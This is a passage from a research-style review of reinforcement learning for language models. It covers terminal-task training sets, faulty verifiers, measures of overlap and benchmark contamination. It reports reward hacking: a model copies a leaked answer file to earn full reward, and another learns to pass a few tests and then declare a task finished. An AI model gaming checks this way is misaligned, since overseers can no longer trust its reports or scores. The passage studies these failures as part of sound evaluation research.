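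| Training set | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 ± 2.7 | 16.1 ± 3.7 |
| TerminalTraj | 45.8 ± 2.7 | 18.0 ± 0.0 |
| SWE-Smith | 47.2 ± 2.2 | 21.0 ± 0.5 |
| TermiGen | 49.4 ± 1.5 | 25.1 ± 1.9 |
| CLI-Gym | 50.7 ± 5.9 | 25.1 ± 1.4 |
| Endless Terminals | 52.6 ± 1.4 | 25.5 ± 1.4 |
| OpenThinker-Agent | 53.0 ± 0.7 | 25.1 ± 3.7 |
| Tmax | 57.2 ± 2.5 | 28.8 ± 1.4 |

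Here Endless Terminals and CLI-Gym are practically tied on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The revised version puts them 3.8 points apart, only about three tasks. The starting model's score moved by more than that between the two versions, from 16.1% to 20.5%, after the researchers changed their harness. The safest reading is that the easy set worked about as well as the hard one, or better.

The way the program filled its batches may explain much of this. Every step used eight groups with mixed results, whichever set the tasks came from. On Endless Terminals, the program filtered out tasks that the model always solved, so the model learned from a harder subset than the 92% average suggests. That average is also from Gemini, which is much stronger than the model in training. But the filtering takes computation, and the comparison gave most sets the same number of steps. With the same number of attempts,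 Endless Terminals would probably have done worse.

The sets also differ in size and in the kinds of work they cover, which could affect the results. Endless Terminals contributed 2,492 tasks and CLI-Gym 1,524. Ivison and colleagues also warn that their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps, so a set may do well because it keeps training stable rather than because of its difficulty or variety.

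The researchers also trained models of other sizes on Tmax's tasks. The tasks are presumably easier for larger models, so the results provide another view of relative difficulty. These are the revised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.5% | 9.4% | 7.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 16.5% | 25.1% | 8.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 21.0% | 33.0% | 12.0 |
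| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42.7% | 44.9% | 2.2 |

The gain is largest for the 9-billion-parameter model, as one might expect if the tasks were too hard for the small models and too easy for the large one. Ivison and colleagues instead suggest that the smaller models have less capacity to learn complex behaviour, and that the largest one had already received more training of this kind.

Scores from other projects are even weaker evidence of task difficulty. CalibForge, for instance, has its own set of 5,431 terminal tasks, and its two models score 32.6% and 47.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The models have 30 and 35 billion parameters and started from different checkpoints, so we can learn little about the tasks by comparing these scores with Tmax's 33.0%.

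The gains from Tmax extended to other kinds of task. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes bugs in real software projects, the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, it rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, or from about 43 to 56 of the 60 questions. The model had a terminal in both tests, so it could write programs to work out the answers. The June version reports a score without the terminal only for the starting model (67.5%), so it is unclear how much of the AIME gain comes from better mathematics and how much from better use of tools.

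Copied text is unlikely to explain the benchmark gains. Ivison and colleagues checked whether any 13 consecutive tokens in a training task's description also appeared in the description of a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0 or Terminal-Bench Lite. They found no matches for Tmax. TerminalTraj was the only set with any overlap, at 0.5% and 0.2% of its tasks, and it produced the smallest gain in the June comparison. This check doesn't detect paraphrases or shared solutions.

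### How faulty verifiers distort difficulty

A measured solve rate reflects the verifier's errors as well as the model's ability. Let p be the true probability that an attempt is correct, a the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts, and r the share of correct attempts that it rejects. Then:

Measured solve rate = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

If a model solves a task 20% of the time and the verifier also accepts 30% of wrong attempts, the measured solve rate is 44%, which makes the task look much easier than it is. If the verifier rejects every attempt, including correct ones, the measured rate is 0% and the task looks impossible.

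Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, found errors of both kinds in Tmax's tasks. One task was to recover the text of a scrolling news ticker from a video. The model's attempt had a similarity of 0.37 to the correct text, below the required 0.85. But the correct text was in a file the model could open, so it copied the file and earned full reward. Another task was to find the largest value in a frequency spectrum. The model found it but got no reward, because the verifier accepted only a different frequency with a much smaller value.

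Such faults are common. The revised Tmax paper reports an audit that classed 76.4% of the tasks as having verifiers that were too weak and 10.9% as leaking their answers. Yao and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, audit the same pool. It classed only 40.4% of the tasks as having verifiers that were too weak and 35.8% as free of faults.

To check GPT-5.4's judgments, Claude Opus 4.8 assessed 120 of the tasks without access to the earlier labels. Claude agreed with GPT-5.4 on 94 of the 105 tasks GPT-5.4 had labelled faulty, but on only 6 of the 15 it had labelled sound. If these rates held across the whole pool, Claude would find only about 21% of it sound. This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers from eight categories and only 15 tasks that GPT-5.4 had labelled sound.

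These audits make the difficulty ranking of the training sets less certain. The June version of Tmax took its low pass@8 as evidence that the tasks were hard, but broken verifiers would also lower pass@8. Ivison and colleagues did not check that each task was solvable when they generated it, whereas Gandhi and colleagues removed every task that o3 always failed. Part of the measured difference in difficulty may therefore come from impossible tasks that stayed in the first set but were removed from the second.

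Ivison and colleagues repaired their tasks for the revised version of the paper. In the June version, they described groups in which every attempt failed as fairly rare, but in the revised version they put the share at about 40%. Stricter verifiers would raise this share, since attempts that used to pass would now fail, although other changes to the training could also have contributed.

Verifier quality may matter more for training than average task difficulty. GPT-5.4 rated 3.3% of TerminalTraj's tasks, 10.1% of TermiGen's and 35.8% of Tmax's as sound. In the June comparison, training on these sets raised the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score by 1.9, 9.0 and 12.7 points respectively. However, these are only three sets, and they differ in many other ways.

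Yao and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a training recipe called River. They removed the tasks that GPT-5.4 had judged faulty, then had GPT-5.4 attempt the rest twice each and removed those it failed both times. About 3,500 of the 14,399 tasks remained. They compared reinforcement learning on these tasks with reinforcement learning on a random selection of the same size, using an 8-billion-parameter model and four terminal benchmarks:

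| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.5 |
| After training on 3,500 random Tmax tasks | 17.7 |
| After training with River | 19.4 |

The random tasks produced about three quarters of River's gain, although most of them probably had faults. Better verifiers may not account for all of the remaining 1.7 points. River's filter also removes hard tasks, because GPT-5.4 has a 49% chance of failing both attempts at a task it solves 30% of the time. River penalises the model for repeating similar commands too, which could explain some of the difference if the random run had no such penalty.

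Yao and colleagues report that, with larger and smaller models, River's average gain over the starting models was 106% larger than Tmax's on Terminal-Bench Lite and 30% larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They took Tmax's scores from the June version, before the repairs, so these figures don't show that River still has an advantage.

A training set can also appear to become easier when the model has only learned to exploit faulty verifiers. In an experiment with TermiGen's tasks, Yao and colleagues gave partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. The model's reward and its score on held-out tasks of the same kind rose, but its benchmark scores fell. It had learned to satisfy a few tests and then declare the task finished. The same partial credit raised benchmark scores when the model had first learned from a wider range of example solutions, so the drop in benchmark scores also depended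 on the starting model.

### The starting solve rate

If verifiers are sound, the solve rate at the start of training is a reasonable first guide to whether a set of tasks will help. The two runs by Marchenko and colleagues described earlier fit this. The run that began at a solve rate of about 30% raised the benchmark score, and the run on MATH, which began at about 77%, did not.

Records from the training runs support the link. KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word choices have moved from the starting model's, reached 0.084 in the first run and only 0.003 in the second, so the second model hardly changed. The successful run made most of its progress early, reaching 46.8% on GSM8K by step 100 and 47.3% by step 140.

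The MATH run also shows why the evaluator should measure the benchmark separately. The model got about 77% of its attempts at the training problems right but scored only 55.7% on the MATH benchmark. The training problems were therefore easier for this model than the test problems, although both sets are called MATH. The model may have seen similar problems in earlier training, or the prompts and settings may have differed.

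MATH can still be useful for training when it is harder for the model. In another run, a related model rose from 25.8% to 74.6% on MATH500 after 140 steps of reinforcement learning on MATH. Its recipe differed in several ways, so the starting rate may not explain the gain.

None of these runs shows how low the starting rate can be. The researchers tried MATH on an early checkpoint, for which it was much harder, but they used a learning rate so small that the model barely changed. Three other runs with that learning rate, on various tasks and checkpoints, also had no effect. A flat score can therefore result from updates that were too small, regardless of how hard the tasks were.

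Some developers aim for a particular solve rate when they create tasks. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write tasks that another model would solve in one to three of eight attempts. This target of 12.5% to 37.5% is somewhat below the range that Decugis and colleagues found best for software tasks.

Running the solver on every new task would be slow, since one attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes. Their method, PROPEL, uses a probe instead, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes the task and predicts whether the solver's success rate would fall in the target range. The task writer earns reward when the prediction is favourable. To evaluate the method, the researchers ran the solver on newly written tasks and counted the share in the range:

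| Type of task | Solver | Before training the task writer | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a program from examples | Qwen2.5-3B | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Inferring a program from examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Fixing bugs in software projects | Qwen3.5-27B | 9.8% | 19.6% |

For the bug-fixing tasks, they allowed only three attempts and counted a task as on target if one or two succeeded. Even after training, at least four in five tasks missed the target in each case. The right difficulty also depends on the solver. In the first two rows, the same untrained task writer hit the target about half as often for the larger solver.

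Eight attempts show only roughly whether a task's solve rate is in the range. A task with a true solve rate of 25% lands in the range 79% of the time, but a task with a rate of 5% also lands there 34% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% does 17% of the time. Selecting tasks this way still shifts the set towards the intended difficulty.

When Wolf and colleagues used a single fixed probe to reward the task writer for hitting the target difficulty, its tasks narrowed to a small range of topics. Using several probes and taking the lowest prediction reduced the problem while keeping most of the gain. Their main measure is the share of tasks in the target range, which doesn't measure how much a solver would improve on a benchmark by training on them.

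### Combining difficulty with task type

A difficulty gap becomes more informative if the evaluator also knows which kinds of benchmark task improved. There are four combinations, and each has a natural explanation and at least one rival:

| Training tasks, compared with the benchmark | Benchmark tasks that improve | Natural explanation | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Same type as training | The model carries out familiar steps more reliably and can complete longer sequences of them | Only the benchmark's easiest tasks improved |
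| Easier | Other types | The model learned general habits, such as better use of tools | The model stopped losing marks for wrong formats or missed time limits |
| Harder | Same type as training | The benchmark lies within the range that the model practised | Faulty verifiers made the training tasks look hard, and the model learned from the easier ones |
| Harder | Other types | The model gained wider ability | The model already had the ability, and training made it use it more often |

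Endless Terminals belongs in the first row because its tasks are similar in type to Terminal-Bench's but much easier. Gandhi and colleagues' best model solved 12 of the 89 benchmark tasks at least once in five attempts. One of these was easy, eight were medium and three were hard, by the benchmark's labels. The starting model solved about one task per run, so many of the 12 are probably gains, and they aren't confined to the easy tasks. This is evidence against the rival explanation, although a breakdown of the starting model's results would be a better test.

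River has the most useful comparison for task types that a model did not train on. Yao and colleagues divided their tasks into eight categories, trained one model on all eight, and trained another on about 800 tasks from only two, debugging and systems. On held-out tasks from all eight categories, the score was 32.3% before reinforcement learning, 53.9% after training on all eight and 49.2% after training on two. Based on task counts inferred from the percentages, the second model gained about as much in the other six categories (17 points) as in the two it trained on (16 points). But all the tasks came from the same generator and used the same harness, so they are more alike than the category names suggest.

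Yao and colleagues explain this by saying that reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model organises its work, while its knowledge of particular commands comes from earlier training. They could predict which attempts at benchmark tasks would succeed from how the model behaved, such as whether it repeated itself or checked its work. Predictions based on which skills it used were little better than guessing. However, a behaviour may predict success without causing it. Rewarding the model for checking its work before finishing made it check more often but did not improve its scores, while penalising repetition raised them.

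Testing a model with harnesses not used in training helps separate broader ability from familiarity with a format. In the June version of Tmax, training raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite by 15 points with the training harness and by 9 to 11 points with three others. Up to about six points of the gain may therefore depend on the training harness, but most of the gain carries over to the others.

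In the case described in the third row, an evaluator should check the verifiers before drawing any conclusion about ability. The evaluator can then remove faulty tasks, measure the difficulty again, and look at which training tasks gave mixed results. If the average solve rate in training is 20% because the model never solves most tasks and usually solves the rest, the model has practised mainly on easy tasks.

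Tmax's AIME result may belong in the second row or the fourth, because no common reference model has attempted both the exam and the training tasks. In either row, a large rise in mathematics scores after training on terminal tasks suggests that the model learned something it can use elsewhere. It may also have been able to do the necessary mathematics already. The starting model solved 72% of the questions, so much of the gain could come from questions it already solved some of the time.

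A benchmark can also fail to show progress if it is much too hard. When Ivison and colleagues applied their recipe to an older model, Qwen 3 8B, its score on Terminal-Bench Lite rose from 11.5% to 17.7%, but its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 6.0% to 5.2%, well within the error. They suggest that Terminal-Bench 2.1 was too difficult to register a modest improvement.

Comparing existing training sets can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of task type, since Endless Terminals and CLI-Gym differ in both. A better experiment would divide one set into easier and harder parts with the same mix of types, train a separate copy of the model on each, and compare the copies on every type and difficulty band of the benchmark. The primacy bias experiments did this for difficulty in mathematics. Training more copies on tasks of equal difficulty but different types would show how much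 of the gain depends on matching the benchmark's task types.

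## How to measure overlap between training tasks and a benchmark

An evaluator needs a measure of how similar two tasks are to decide whether a benchmark's tasks match the training tasks. Researchers use "overlap" for at least four kinds of similarity, and two tasks can be similar in one way but very different in another.

### Four kinds of overlap

Suppose one training task is to count the ways five people can sit in a row. A benchmark task might be to count the ways five people can sit around a circular table. Almost all the words are the same, but the method differs because rotating the circle doesn't produce a new arrangement. Another might be to count the ways a shop can line up five different hats in its window. It shares few words with the training task, but the same method solves both.

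| Kind of overlap | Two tasks overlap if | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Text | they share wording | n-gram matching, TF-IDF |
| Task type | they belong to the same category, such as counting problems | category labels |
| Required skill | a method that solves one also solves the other | judgment by an expert or a language model |
| Effect on the model | training on one raises the solve rate on the other | training experiments |

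To explain a benchmark gain, the evaluator needs to know how the training tasks affected the model. Measuring this effect takes the most compute, so most studies measure another kind of overlap instead. The gradient similarity that Chen, He and Zhao calculated for hard problems approximates the effect with less compute.

### What each measure detects and misses

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of all the training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. The developers found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data, and removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks they report. They warn that the search can't find a paraphrased or translated benchmark task. Changing every eighth token would also hide a copy. The 13-gram check on Tmax's tasks requires a longer match,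 so fewer changes would hide a copy from it.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much overlap filtering methods miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which they define as training tasks that are worded differently from a benchmark task but teach what is needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the programming competition site CodeForces. When they ran published filtering methods on these duplicates, the best method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

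TF-IDF is more tolerant of small edits. It represents a text by the words or short strings of characters in it, and gives more weight to the rare ones. In its basic form:

Weight of a term = number of times it occurs in the text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the term)

The similarity of two texts is the cosine similarity of their lists of TF-IDF weights. Changing a few words lowers it only slightly. But TF-IDF would still rate the row and circle problems as similar and the row and hats problems as different, which is the opposite of what would predict whether the same method solves both.

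An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces from a text, trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing embeddings can find duplicates that are worded differently, but it also matches texts that merely share a topic. Spiesberger and colleagues examined the training texts most similar to each benchmark problem and found that 60–85% of those with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, while almost none at the low end were. For CodeForces, the most similar text was a duplicate for only 28% of problems. They therefore used embeddings to make a shortlist and had a language model judge each pair. The judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that people had labeled as non-duplicates, but it missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task contained the other.

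They also tested whether a text's embedding similarity to benchmark items predicts how training on it affects the model's score. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require reasoning, Olmo 3 scored 66% before this training. Training on worked solutions to semantic duplicates of half the mysteries raised the score to about 86–88%. Training instead on the most similar texts that were not duplicates gave scores between 65% and 69%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on similar texts lowered the score from 37% to 23%.

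Category labels such as "geometry" or "debugging" are easy to apply and explain, and they don't depend on how a task is worded. But they are coarse. Two geometry problems may share no steps, while a geometry problem and an algebra problem may both require solving the same quadratic equation.

### Comparing close and distant tasks with equal starting rates

Solve rates provide a way to estimate the effect without training a second model. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

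1. Before looking at any results, rate each benchmark task for closeness to the training tasks, preferably by required skill. Put the clear cases into a close group and a distant group.
2. Measure every task's initial solve rate, and select tasks so that both groups have the same spread of rates. Then run a fresh batch of attempts for the baseline, to avoid regression to the mean.
3. Evaluate both groups at several checkpoints under the same conditions.
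4. Subtract the rise in the distant group from the rise in the close group.

Suppose a benchmark has 40 close tasks and 60 distant ones:

| | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close tasks | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Distant tasks | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The whole benchmark rises from 20% to 43%. If the close tasks had improved only as much as the distant ones, it would have risen to 35%. Closeness therefore accounts for 8 of the 23 points, and the other 15 came from something that helped both groups.

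The number of tasks limits the precision. If the rise varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25²/40 + 0.25²/60), or about 0.05, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.30. More attempts per task would narrow the interval only a little, because most of the variation is between tasks.

Intermediate checkpoints help explain the gains in both groups. If both groups improve together for the first 50 steps and only the close group keeps improving, the early gain probably came from something general, such as learning to give answers in the required format.

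The evaluator needs to compare close and distant tasks with equal starting solve rates, because the same improvement looks larger on tasks with middling rates. Suppose training triples the odds of success on every task. A task at 0.05 rises to 0.14, and one at 0.30 rises to 0.56. If the close tasks started at 0.30 and the distant ones at 0.05, the close tasks would gain about three times as much even though closeness had no effect.

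*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) contains a comparison with this problem. It used the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams to test models trained by reinforcement learning, and found that several improved much more on the 2024 exam than on the 2025 one. LIMR, for example, rose from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 2024 exam but went from 8.7% to 7.8% on the 2025 one. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting. But the 2025 exam was harder for the starting model. The change in odds that took 20.7% to 30.7% would take 8.7% only to about 14%, so the starting rates could account for a little under half of the difference in gains between the exams. Chance could account for some of the rest, because each exam has only 30 questions.

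Yang's study of 20 trained models allows a rough comparison between subjects. All 20 trained on competition mathematics, while physics made up at most about 1% of nearly every training set whose makers describe its contents. Among models whose starting versions usually had room to finish their answers, greater reliability added about 3 points on physics and 8 on competition mathematics. The difference fits the idea that closeness to the training tasks matters, but Yang did not match the subjects on starting solve rate, and the two averages cover different groups of models.

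Economists call the final subtraction in the matched design a difference in differences, and matching on difficulty is common in educational testing. The full design isn't an established procedure for RLVR, though, so anyone who uses it has to defend its assumptions.

### When the comparison misleads

The main assumption is that solve rates in the two groups would have risen equally if the training set had contained no tasks close to the benchmark. Equal starting rates don't guarantee this. Benchmark tasks in the close group might have shorter solutions, for example, or a format that the model can learn quickly. Developers also tend to collect the kinds of tasks that respond well to training, so the close group may contain the tasks that would have improved fastest anyway.

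The comparison also assumes that training on close tasks doesn't help with distant ones. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments show how badly this can fail. They trained Olmo 3 on worked solutions to exact copies of half of a benchmark's problems, then tested it on both halves:

| | Before | Problems in training | Other problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 0.6 |
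| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 5.0 |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 14.2 |

On MuSR, the subtraction would suggest that closeness hardly mattered, although the model gained 21 points from training on MuSR. The mysteries all come from the same generator, so practice on some of them helped with the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization if related benchmarks don't improve too. Their related benchmark for MuSR stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, so a modest improvement might not have shown up. These experiments trained the model to imitate worked solutions, and the spillover could be larger or smaller in reinforcement learning.

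If benchmark tasks close to the training set improve about as much as distant ones, the model may have gained wider ability, or the distant tasks may not have been distant enough. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator can add a third group of tasks from another benchmark with similar starting solve rates.

### Retraining without the close tasks

A stronger test is to train a second copy of the model from the same starting checkpoint without the close training tasks. The evaluator replaces them with other tasks of similar difficulty, so that both runs have the same amount of useful practice. The effect of the close tasks is then:

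Effect = solve rate after full training − solve rate after training without close tasks

Suppose the second run takes the close benchmark tasks from 0.20 to 0.42 and the distant ones from 0.20 to 0.32. Removing the close training tasks then lowers the final score by 0.13 on the first group and 0.03 on the second. The earlier comparison gave a difference of 0.20 between the groups, but half of that remains in the second run (0.42 − 0.32), so that half can't have come from the removed tasks. The close benchmark tasks were easier to improve on. The retraining test also shows that the close training tasks raised the score on distant benchmark tasks by 0.03, a spillover that couldn't be seen from the subtraction.

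In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) ran a version of this test with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Singh generated 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible values. Only a private record shows which value is correct, so a model that hasn't seen the record can only guess. Singh used two models and two programming languages, and for each combination trained two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. Each adapter learned the records for a different half of the tasks. Every task therefore has one result with exposure to its record and one without, so task difficulty is the same in both conditions.

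Exposure during training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points above the chance level of 25%, and still raised it by 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the names and structure of the data in the tasks. These gains are modest, given that the training data repeated each record 32 times. Finding a benchmark task in the training data doesn't show how much the model learned from it.

Developers could use the same arrangement in reinforcement learning by training two copies of a model and leaving a different half of the close tasks out of each copy's training. This requires at least one more full training run, and probably several, because two runs can differ by chance.

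### Duan's study of which problems improve

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) provides strong evidence against inferring overlap from a model's results, even though this would be much easier than measuring overlap directly. If a model improves most on geometry, for example, its training set did not necessarily contain a lot of geometry.

Duan examined 18 training runs on two base models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Eight runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most came from different research groups, with different algorithms and training sets. Sixteen were public checkpoints, and Duan trained the other two by on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's word probabilities on the student's own attempts.

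The test set had up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Of these, 1,264 came from established benchmarks, after Duan removed problems that matched any in six public training sets. The other 268 came from competitions held in 2025 and 2026. Usually, each base model made 256 attempts per problem and each trained model made 64. The main analysis covers problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts.

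Duan first asked how well the gains on individual problems could be predicted at all. The method splits the runs on one base model into two halves, averages each problem's gain within each half, and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of averages. Duan used Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the problems. A standard formula converts r into R, the reliability of the average over all the runs:

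R = 2r / (1 + r)

The noise ceiling, √R, is the highest correlation that any prediction made before training can be expected to reach, since part of the measured average is noise. For example, if two halves of the runs correlate at 0.68, R is 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90.

| | DeepSeek base model | Qwen base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on predictions | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Problems in the main analysis | 156 | 249 |
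| Unrelated runs compared | 5 | 8 |
| Variation in one run's gains that all runs share | 28% | 36% |
| Variation due to sampling | 5% | 7% |
| Remainder, specific to the run | 67% | 57% |

Independent runs on the same base model thus improve largely the same problems, on average. Part of this similarity is artificial. Every gain in the table is measured against the same baseline attempts, so a problem with an unlucky baseline appears to improve in every run. With separate baselines, the ceilings fall to 0.80 and 0.84, which are still high.

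The correlation between the two base models' average gains was much lower, at 0.25 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.42) on 152 problems that both could sometimes solve. Noise explains little of this, since dividing 0.25 by both ceilings for these problems (0.90 and 0.91) gives about 0.31. The low correlation is more surprising because, according to Hochlehnert and colleagues' list of models, the DeepSeek model is itself a version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with further training on worked solutions. That training seems to have changed which problems the model later improved on during reinforcement learning.

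Duan also compared each problem with the combined public training sets, using TF-IDF on strings of four and five characters. For the DeepSeek model, the correlation between a problem's gain and its similarity to the nearest training problem was 0.04, which corresponds to about 0.2% of the predictable variation. Removing the quarter of problems most similar to the training data left the agreement between all eight runs unchanged, with a ceiling of 0.94. Labels assigned by a language model for topic, number of steps and similar features accounted for only 2% of the predictable variation.

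So an improvement by one of these models on a certain set of problems doesn't show that its training set contained many similar ones. Other groups' runs improved on many of the same problems after training on different sets. One of Duan's distillation runs used a single training problem, and its gains still followed the pattern of the other runs fairly closely, although it partly inherited this pattern from its teacher.

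The study doesn't rule out an effect of overlap. It excluded the closest matches, and one training set alone contained 89% of the Omni-MATH problems Duan had considered. The remaining problems were all competition mathematics, so even the most distant ones were fairly close to the training data. With 156 problems, sampling error would also allow a true correlation from about −0.12 to 0.20. TF-IDF measures similarity in wording, so the result provides little evidence about overlap in the skills required.

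Duan compared similarity to the combined training sets with the average gain over all runs. If one run's training set helped with a particular group of problems, most of that effect would count as run-specific variation, which makes up more than half of the total variation. A better test would compare each run's gains with similarity to its own training set. The results may also differ for models much larger than 1.5 billion parameters and for tasks outside mathematics.

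Duan's results affect how an evaluator should match close and distant tasks. Among the rarely solved problems, the correlation between initial solve rate and gain was only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other, so groups with equal starting rates can still differ a lot in how easily they improve. The gains of one existing checkpoint predicted those of a new run better, with average correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. If someone has already trained the same base model on different data, the evaluator could also match the groups on that model's gains. Matching on answer format would help too, because the Qwen model often failed to give a final answer in the required form and tended to gain more on the problems where this happened most.

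### Contamination as the extreme case

Overlap is greatest when the benchmark tasks are in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, although the developers had filtered it. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise, but no one has reported a run without them. The developers have since fixed the error.

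Contamination can also come from earlier training, where a comparison between the reinforcement learning tasks and the benchmark won't find it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for it by giving models only the first 60% of each problem's text and asking them to continue. The table shows how often the model reproduced the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
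|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems. It could hardly have worked these out with much of the question missing. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, it answered 2% correctly. The model had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems with their solutions. LIMR, which improved on the 2024 AIME but not on the 2025 one, started from this same Qwen model, so recall may be another reason for that difference.

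The finding helps explain why reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right, raised Qwen models' MATH-500 scores in earlier work. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the same training had little effect on Llama's scores or lowered them. Much of Qwen's gain came from adapting to the chat format, because before this training the model scored far better on the questions without that format.

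For the rest, they propose that random rewards strengthen what the model already remembers. Clipping typically keeps a word's probability within 20% of its earlier value in each update. If a word has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect. Random updates then tend to make likely words more likely, including the words of memorised answers.

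To test this, the researchers generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems, but random rewards did not. The researchers conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, caused the earlier gains. The evidence of memorisation is very strong, but the evidence for this conclusion is weaker because the new test differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Its problems involve long decimal calculations, and its scoring gave partial credit for near misses. A set of new competition problems would make a better comparison.

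Many RLVR experiments, including several described earlier, use Qwen2.5 models and MATH problems. A rising solve rate in these experiments may partly reflect better recall. Contamination could also contribute to Duan's findings, since every run on a base model would tend to improve the same partly memorized problems. But it can't be the main explanation, because the noise ceiling was also 0.89 for both models on the competition problems from 2025 and 2026.

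Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, show that reinforcement learning on clean tasks can bring out the effects of earlier contamination. They continued pretraining four small models on 25 billion tokens, with and without five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test problems near the beginning. By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over the clean ones. They then trained both versions on the benchmarks' training problems, which included no test problems. After GRPO, the contaminated versions led by more than two points on both benchmarks.

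To see how much of the lead was specific to the leaked problems, they subtracted the lead on GSMPlus, a set of edited GSM8K problems:

Contamination-gap difference = lead of the contaminated model on GSM8K − its lead on GSMPlus

Models trained on worked solutions gained almost nothing on GSMPlus from the contamination. Models trained with GRPO did gain, and in larger ones the gains on GSM8K and GSMPlus were closer in size. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that GRPO turns leaked problems into more general ability. But GSMPlus is a weak test of generality, because its problems are edited versions of GSM8K's and remembering the originals could help directly. The similar pattern they found on HumanEval is better evidence, because its problems are not edited copies of MBPP's. Their error bars leave out differences between training runs, which could be as large as effects of a few points.

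OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark in February 2026. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from public software projects, whose code and bug fixes are common training material. To find out what models remembered of the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini did so when given only the task's ID.

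Faulty tests made contamination harder to separate from ability. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct fix under any other name would fail. A model that remembers the original code has an advantage on such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to the release notes of the software version that introduced the required parameter. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score over the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). When a model starts solving tasks like these, that is better evidence that it was exposed to them than that it became more skilled.

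OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there and no model reproduced a complete fix. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

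## Whether a rising score shows general capability

A model has become better at work in general only if it has also improved on the kinds of task that its training left out. A rising benchmark score may not show this, even when no benchmark task has leaked into training, because the developer may have trained the model on thousands of tasks of the same kinds as those in the benchmark.

### Two meanings of distribution shift

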